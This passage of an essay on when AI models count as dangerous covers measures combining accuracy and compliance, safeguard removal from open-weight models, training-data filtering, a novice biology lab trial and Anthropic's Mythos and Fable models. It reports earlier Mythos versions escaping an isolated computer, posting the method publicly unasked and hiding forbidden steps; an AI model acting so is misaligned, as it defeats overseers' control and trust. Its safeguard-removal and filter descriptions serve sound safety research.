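Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine skill and refusal in a single number. What they call a model's effective dangerous capability is its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore estimate it from two separate measurements:

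Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

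Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. A standard correction removes this effect:

Corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets a quarter of its guesses right and scores 70%. The correction brings the score back to 60%. The following numbers are invented to show how the measure behaves.

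| Invented model | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Corrected accuracy × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the material and refuses | 70% | 60% | 2% | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Same model without safeguards | 70% | 60% | 90% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Never learned the material, doesn't refuse | 25% | 0% | 90% | 0.225 | 0 |

Without the correction, the ignorant model looks 16 times as dangerous as the one that refuses, although it can only give an attacker guesses. With the correction, it scores zero, as it should. The first two rows describe the same knowledge, but their scores differ by a factor of 45.

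Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found this pattern in Meta's Llama-3 models, testing sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With safeguards in place, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biological requests, though one complied much more often. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that Meta's safety training had mainly affected the models' willingness to answer and left their knowledge intact.

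Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Corrected for guessing, these figures become 40% and 80%, so the largest model knew about twice as much of the material, rather than about 50% more as the uncorrected figures suggest. Effective dangerous capability grew with size in the models without safeguards but stayed low at every size for most of the models with them. A developer that tested only the models with safeguards would have missed the increase.

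Even the corrected figures are probably too high. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the biology part of WMDP gets 46% right. The correction would convert that score to 28% knowledge, though a person using this trick might know no biology. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the answers are correct but the test-taker isn't trying to do biology. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone.

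The measure has other weaknesses, some of which Dombrowski and colleagues point out. If a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on related subjects, the product overstates the danger. They studied only Llama-3 and one other family of models, and neither had safeguards designed to survive retraining. Some ways of removing safeguards made the models' answers to ordinary questions noticeably worse, which multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal.

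Multiplying the two factors also hides why a score is low. A knowledgeable model that almost always refuses can get the same score as an ignorant one that always answers, but only the first becomes dangerous when someone removes the refusals. The first row of the table may fairly describe what the public encounters with a closed model, whose developer can keep its safeguards in place, but the second row is the relevant one for an open-weight model. The capability criterion therefore needs separate measures of how much the model knows and how easily someone can raise its compliance.

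### Models that never learned the material

The third row of the table suggests that developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard, so that a model would have little to reveal even without refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents that appeared to contain knowledge related to biological threats.

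The stronger filter removed more than 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. On a version of the test without visible answer choices, which makes guessing harder, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them further on scientific text about the subjects the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. (A step is one round of adjustments to the parameters, and a token is a word or part of a word.) The models remained substantially resistant to relearning this material throughout. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

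The attack was large for an experiment of this kind but small compared with the model's original training, which used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. It took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, or 34 processor-hours. The attacker in the gpt-oss study had a seven-figure budget, which would buy hundreds of thousands of processor-hours at a few dollars each. *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives good evidence that filtering can stop a hobbyist from restoring the knowledge, but almost none about whether it can stop a wealthy and patient attacker. The evidence is still useful because the capability criterion covers only skills that are easily elicited.

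OpenAI had tried a weaker version of this for gpt-oss, filtering hazardous biological material from the training data and cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found little difference in biology. Halving the biology text apparently reduces what a model learns from it by less than half. Filtering has also worked less well for at least one open model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, because further training restored part of the missing ability.

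### Information in the prompt

A more basic limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 questions about biological threats, in two forms. In the closed-book form, a model had to rely on what it had learned. In the open-book form, the prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well.

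The models had not learned certain facts, but they had learned to read scientific English, find the relevant part of a passage and apply it to a question. Removing that general skill would ruin the model. Adding a second kind of safeguard made the models worse at using threat-related passages, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained a model and supplied the passages.

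How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues think a model offers limited help if the attacker can easily search for the information without it. That seems right for a single fact in a short summary. A strong model might help more by combining a hundred difficult papers and explaining them to a beginner. The open-book test didn't measure that, because it put the answer in one short passage.

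The limit could even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train its model without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which only trusted users could connect to the model. A thief who copied only the model would not get the knowledge, but a vaccine laboratory would still get the help it needed. This partly answers the objection that dangerous skills are too useful to give up.

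### Was the skill ever inherent?

If developers can leave a skill out, one might conclude that it was never inherent. They can build a model that lacks knowledge of biological threats but still writes, reasons and answers questions about other subjects. On this view, the knowledge is optional, and calling it inherent confuses a company's choice with the nature of the system.

A poisonous solvent is inherently poisonous even if a factory can replace it with a harmless one. Chemists don't use "inherent" to mean "found in every system of this kind", which is the meaning that would make the objection decisive. Similarly, the possibility of a filtered model shows that the danger isn't inherent in language models in general, but an unfiltered model still contains the knowledge, as does every copy of it. If anything, the Wikipedia experiment supports calling the danger inherent, since after training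 on unrelated text, the model recovered knowledge that a safeguard was supposed to suppress.

The experiments weaken the objection that nobody could separate the dangerous part of a biological skill from general ability in biology. O'Brien and colleagues picked out roughly that part with a keyword list and a fairly small classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Their filters were crude and probably removed a good deal of harmless science too, but the models kept their other abilities.

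Cyber skill may be harder to leave out than dangerous biology, much of which a model could lack and still have good general knowledge. When gpt-oss failed to break into networks, it was mostly because it lacked persistence and general competence with tools. A developer who improves those abilities for ordinary programming will probably improve the model's attacks as well, and leaving out documents about hacking might make little difference. If so, it would be hard to build a skilled programming model without some cyber danger.

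O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar difference between knowledge and propensities. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data, while a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise without the filtered documents. This is a hypothesis, but it creates a problem for anyone who reserves "inherent" for values and propensities because skills are optional. If it is right, a tendency to comply with harmful requests is harder to leave out than to change afterwards, but retraining changes it easily, so by that standard it would be optional too.

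The evidence from filtering comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology questions, so even that model was far from expert. They also tested no model that could reason at length or use tools. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones. *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes treating capability control as a separate goal, mentions this possibility and adds that a filter has to find nearly all the relevant documents to remove a capability completely.

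### Two goals for a developer

*Position* criticises the usual treatment of capability control as part of alignment. Aligned behaviour depends on context, but the limits the paper proposes would hold in every context. For example, a system would never give detailed practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asked or why.

The paper also distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, as the Llama-3 results illustrate. Filtering and unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget, both aim to remove them. However, there is evidence that unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge later returns.

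Separating alignment from capability control could help developers see how much each one reduces performance. *Position* conjectures that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. For example, a model that refuses harmless chemistry questions may follow its users' intentions well in other respects. The paper offers no experiment that separates the two effects, so this remains a guess.

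The proposal favours the capability criterion over the behaviour criterion. *Position* gives developers a reason to restrict what even an aligned model can do, because other people may deliberately try to elicit a capability from it. Developers would have no reason to restrict an aligned model if good values and good behaviour were enough to make it safe in itself.

The support is only partial, because *Position* defines capability control as restrictions on permissible behaviour and counts outside filters as one way to achieve it. Someone who holds the behaviour criterion could accept the same restrictions as ways to make a system behave well. A perfect outside filter would satisfy the paper's definition even if the model still had the skill. Under the capability criterion, that model would still be dangerous if anyone could easily obtain it without the filter, whereas a model that had never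 learned the material would not be.

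## A laboratory trial with novices: does a skilled model make people more dangerous?

The open-weight experiments measured what a model knows and how easily someone can extract it, but not whether a person who reads the model's answers could do the work. The capability criterion's fourth premise, that the skill makes mass harm materially easier, is partly a claim about people. The most direct test is to give a model to one group, give a similar group everything except the model, and compare what the two groups achieve.

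*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this kind in a physical laboratory.

### Two groups and five tasks

The trial ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they weren't a cross-section of the public.

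An independent statistician assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, scientific papers, YouTube and similar resources. The 77 people in the model group could use all of these and the leading language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. This suits a test of the capability criterion, which concerns what a model is able to do regardless of its safeguards.

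The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues treated growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus as the core of the work. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask another person for help.

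The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure in advance, so it couldn't switch to a more favorable one later. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provided some of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

### Four people against five

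The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the model group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The percentages in the paper and in Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Task | Model group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
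|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Joining DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead, so the trial gives no real reason to think that the models held people back. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

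The results are much harder to reconcile with a very large effect. Only four people in the model group finished the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, or about 9 and 21 people.

The internet group also did worse than predicted, so the tasks were harder than almost everyone had thought, which weakened the trial. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

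The team also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks and adjusted for differences in their difficulty and in the participants' ability. The team estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed if they also had a model, though any number from 7 to 26 is plausible. The team put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%.

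Other results also favored the model group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and its members grew cells about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 in the model group grew the cells, compared with 40 of 64 in the internet group. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons and leaves out everyone who dropped out. Most likely, the models gave modest help with single tasks. The results fall well short of showing that the models made mass harm easier.

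### On paper the models were already ahead of the experts

The result surprised many specialists because written tests had suggested the opposite. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, recalls in a piece for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models used, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site compares doing well on such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which a person can do without being able to drive.

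Studies of people using models for tasks on a computer have also found large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts.

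The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, and a few novices found some of the questions online. The written and multiple-choice results also depend on only ten people, who each answered many questions. Still, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Another study produced a similar figure, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington think tank. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference looks a little larger than it is if the odds are read as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the other group. That is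 still a big improvement, but in writing plans rather than carrying them out.

One explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory results is that novices don't make full use of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a well-known virology test, experts scored 22% on average, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Those models were newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison isn't exact. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

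Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues report that when participants had to choose pieces of DNA and the materials to join them, the models frequently suggested incorrect ones. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, told Hindustan Times that the models quickly produced answers "that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of participants' conversations with the models. They also found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

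The trial counts against written tests of capability at least as much as it counts against the fourth premise. The premise would be seriously weakened if a model that really had the skill still couldn't help anyone. But a model that regularly picks the wrong materials doesn't reliably succeed at the task when it tries, so on Harding and Sharadin's account it lacks that part of the skill, however well it does on a written test.

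The objection that success in a test doesn't show danger is therefore right about written biology tests, but it doesn't show that models with high scores are safe. Righetti points out that companies could once rule out some risks because their models did worse than experts on these tests. Now that the models do better, companies can't use the scores to rule out those risks, and evaluators need slower, more realistic studies to find out what the models add to people's abilities.

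### Hands and materials

Sceptics think such studies will keep finding little effect because information was never the main obstacle. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. Beginners lack the feel for the work, which biologists acquire by failing repeatedly under someone more experienced. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that a textbook alone can't teach someone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

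Even a person skilled at laboratory work would need materials, equipment and a way to use the result as a weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long path. The trial left out most of the other steps. Participants had a stocked laboratory, simplified versions of some tasks and a virus that is easier to make than influenza, yet 144 of the 153 didn't complete the core tasks. An attacker without a laboratory would presumably do worse.

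The trial gives less support to the idea that manual skill is the main barrier. Growing cells depends heavily on technique, so Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, yet 42 of the 76 people in the internet group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching videos can replace some in-person training. Novices did much worse at joining DNA, and a large part of their difficulty was choosing the right pieces, which a more accurate model could help with.

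Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that if a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance, and that help with one or two steps would barely change this.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but the trial suggests they aren't. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at joining DNA and 9 at producing the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both. At least five did, probably because some people are good at laboratory work in general. The same multiplication can also support the other side of the argument. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all of them would rise from 0.8% to 2.8%. Failure would still be by far the most likely outcome, but the model would have made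 success more than three times as likely, and the fourth premise depends on that increase.

### Newer models, trained users and rare successes

The models tested are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, and a 2026 model that got both right. This improvement removes one documented cause of failure, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so whether better advice leads to more successes is still unknown.

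Evidence from trials like this will usually come late. According to METR, the trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still a useful guide. He thinks this would be acceptable for models whose safeguards a company can tighten later, but not for releases that nobody can take back. Open-weight models fall into the second group.

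Trained biologists might also misuse a model. They already have the practical skills and perhaps a laboratory, ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. The trial didn't test them, and Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run. CSIS describes one sign of what experts can do with AI. In August 2026, researchers reported that they had used models trained on genetic sequences to design new viruses that infect bacteria. They reported that 16 of the nearly 300 designs they made in the laboratory worked. They needed specially adapted models, a lot of screening and their own expertise, so the result doesn't suggest that a beginner could do the same.

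A model meets the capability criterion if it makes mass harm materially easier, even if it helps only experts. The weapons example in the 2023 US order was narrower because it concerned lowering the barrier for non-experts. A model that helped only trained virologists might not have fit that example, even though they are the people best placed to cause a catastrophe.

The remaining reply is about stakes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* discusses an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may be many malicious people of average ability. He argues that if all of them had an easy way to kill millions, one would eventually use it. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Transformer adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological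 attack, but Amodei fears that AI will supply the expertise.

Even a small effect could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempted attack in 10,000 succeeds without a model, that two in 10,000 succeed with one, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model then adds an average of ten deaths per attempt, although nearly every attempt fails with or without it. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of people in each group to detect the difference, so a null result from 153 people can't rule it out. But the possibility of such an effect isn't evidence of uplift, since almost any tool looks dangerous if one assumes a large enough disaster and an improvement in the odds too small to detect. That possibility is a good reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't prove the fourth premise.

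### Measuring the distance to a harm

These disagreements are partly about which person and which harm the evaluator has in mind. In the August 2026 CSIS article, Carter Musheno proposes that evaluators specify both, then measure how much closer a model's skill moves that actor towards that harm.

Musheno compares an actor's path to causing harm to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for the actor. The rungs are the actor's resources, including money, expertise, equipment, materials and access. A novice starts with few rungs and a state laboratory with most of them. A model can add some, for instance by explaining a technique or diagnosing a failure, but it can't supply materials. The same model may therefore be enough to get a trained team over the gate while leaving a novice far below it.

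An evaluation would record the harm, the actor, what the actor already has, the obstacle that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required expertise. It would also record which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the skill helps defenders too. Hong and colleagues' trial provides much of this information for one kind of actor, a novice in a stocked laboratory. It shows where novices get stuck, how often, and roughly how much a mid-2025 model helped. The trial left out the steps before and after the laboratory work, so it can't be used to judge how far a novice is from a weapon.

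Musheno says a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", which is close to the fourth premise. Like marginal risk, this definition makes a comparison with what the actor already has, but for one kind of user. Musheno also writes that dangerous capabilities emerge from the relationship between a model's skills, the actor, the work and the surroundings, which sounds more like the context criterion.

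The two can be combined if the claim names the actor as well as the date. "This model is dangerous in the hands of any trained virologist, given the defences of 2026" is equally true or false of every copy of the model, wherever it is. Each added condition makes the claim easier to test but a little less about the model alone. The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has measured most of the rungs. The ladders in the article are Musheno's judgement, and two evaluators could easily draw different ones.

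### What developers and experts reported in autumn 2026

On 10 September Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the report describes five cases in which people used the models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, people sought help with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for such research, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

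These cases show that people are asking for help, but not that the help brought anyone closer to a weapon. Honest scientists also write grant applications, and Anthropic admits that intent is hard to determine. The company takes the cases as evidence that research efforts linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls, though not as a sign of an imminent threat. If the company is right, the users of most concern are trained people with institutional backing, whom the trial with novices didn't cover.

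Anthropic's assessment of its own models is more relevant to the fourth premise. It judged that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, so the trial and the assessment are reasonably consistent. ABC News reports that the company says it can no longer give the same assurance for its current models, and it has added stronger safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but the company's inability to rule out a danger does not show that the danger exists. It remains an open question whether the newest models' biological skills make them inherently dangerous under the capability criterion.

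Outside experts are worried, but they do not agree on how large the risk is. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, cited by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Because the question covered both the present and the near future, fewer may believe that the risk has already risen. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that there is no scientific consensus on the level of risk, but that scientists and policymakers are unprepared. Jason Hausenloy, one of Zhang's co-authors, told the newspaper that he expects a sudden advance in biology like the recent one in cyber skills, and possibly a real bioweapon incident within a year. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*,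 published in October, notes that developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities comparable to those of the leading closed ones. Removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly easy, which supports the premise that someone can remove a model's safeguards. The fourth premise can't be fully tested because, as Guerra told The Irish Times, nobody can run a study in which someone builds a biological weapon. RAND proposes putting obstacles at every stage of the path to a weapon, by controlling access to information, screening orders for genetic material, watching for misuse and preparing to respond. Some governments are also funding research. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according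 to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

All of these reports are about people using models. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological-weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. In biology, a person still has to do the lab work, so a model's skill is an uncertain guide to the harm it could do. Cyber skill is easier to judge, because a model that breaks into a test network has carried out the attack itself.

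## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model with two levels of safeguards

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional cyber skills, and decided not to offer it to the public. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it tested the model and what it found, gives those skills as the main reason. During testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited, without human guidance, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, because the same skills could speed up attacks if the model were available to everyone.

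The company called the skills "inherently dual-use" but never called the model inherently dangerous. Still, it withheld the model because of what people could do with it, not because of any harmful goal, and that reasoning is close to the capability criterion.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms of access allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited another 150 organisations in June, including power and water utilities and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, though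 this figure doesn't measure how likely such an attack is.

Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to its general ability with software, because a model that can understand and change a complex program can also find flaws in it. If so, the company could not have left the skill out, as researchers did with dangerous biology, without making the model worse at programming. Anthropic planned to keep Mythos Preview restricted and build safeguards that would let the public use later models of the same strength. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted the plan on his blog, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

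### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's own simulated networks, although these were probably not equal in difficulty to "The Last Ones".

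The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the increase from three to six. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is clearer evidence of progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute concluded that a model's skill can jump without a new release. A claim that "Mythos Preview" is dangerous therefore needs to name a version as well as a date. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's restrictions did not keep this level of skill rare for long.

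The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack, so the results measure Mythos Preview's ability, not whether it would attack on its own initiative. AI Security Institute staff concluded that it can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but they couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

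A success rate of 3 in 10 is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But if someone is watching the network, the first failure might end the attack. The test is therefore strong evidence of a skill and weaker evidence that the skill makes mass harm materially easier. Breaking into one small company isn't mass harm, though a model that can do it unaided could try many companies at once.

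### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released by essentially every available measure, but thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any of its predecessors. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs and follow the guide to more remote places.

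As a hypothetical example, if a new model misbehaved a tenth as often as the old one, but each incident did 20 times as much damage, the expected damage would double. People also tend to give a better model harder work, wider access and less supervision, so it has more opportunities to do damage.

Anthropic had seen incidents of this kind with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and message a researcher. It did so, then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Earlier versions took steps they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic found no clear case of such a cover-up in the final version. It believes the model was trying to finish users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own.

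These findings are a problem for the behaviour criterion. By that criterion, Anthropic's evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was the least dangerous model the company had made, yet it was the one the company kept from the public.

A supporter of the behaviour criterion can reply that the company focused on the wrong danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to look beyond what a malicious user could ask for and consider what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, adds that a model can seem aligned without being aligned, and that a model this capable has the incentive and the ability to seem aligned.

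Both points are reasonable, but they make skill more important to the argument about behaviour. The tendency to post its attempts on a website matters in Mythos Preview because those attempts work, whereas a weak model that posted its failed attempts would only be a nuisance.

### One set of parameters in three products

Just over two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic (2026) described them as two configurations of one model. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* explains that the company applies the safeguards while the model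 is running, in a layer separate from the model's parameters.

Anthropic released their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. These too have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, and a third product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1.

| Product | Who can use it | What it does with cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The general public | Helps people find flaws in source code, but filters block offensive work |
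| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Has looser filters for approved work, in the life sciences first and in cyber soon after |
| Claude Security | All customers of Claude Enterprise | Scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review |

At launch, Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

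Fable's cyber filter works in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags conversations that seem related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines those conversations and helps determine which to block. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

The filters greatly affect what a user gets. In one test, Anthropic showed the models flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, and asked for working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Anthropic published no score on this test for Fable 5.1. Its cyber tests had triggered the filters throughout, so its results would have been nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8.

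### Which of them is inherently dangerous?

The answer depends on whether "an AI" means the trained model or the product people use. If it means the model, "Fable 5.1" and "Mythos 5.1" are two names for the same AI, so they either both meet or both fail any criterion based only on the model.

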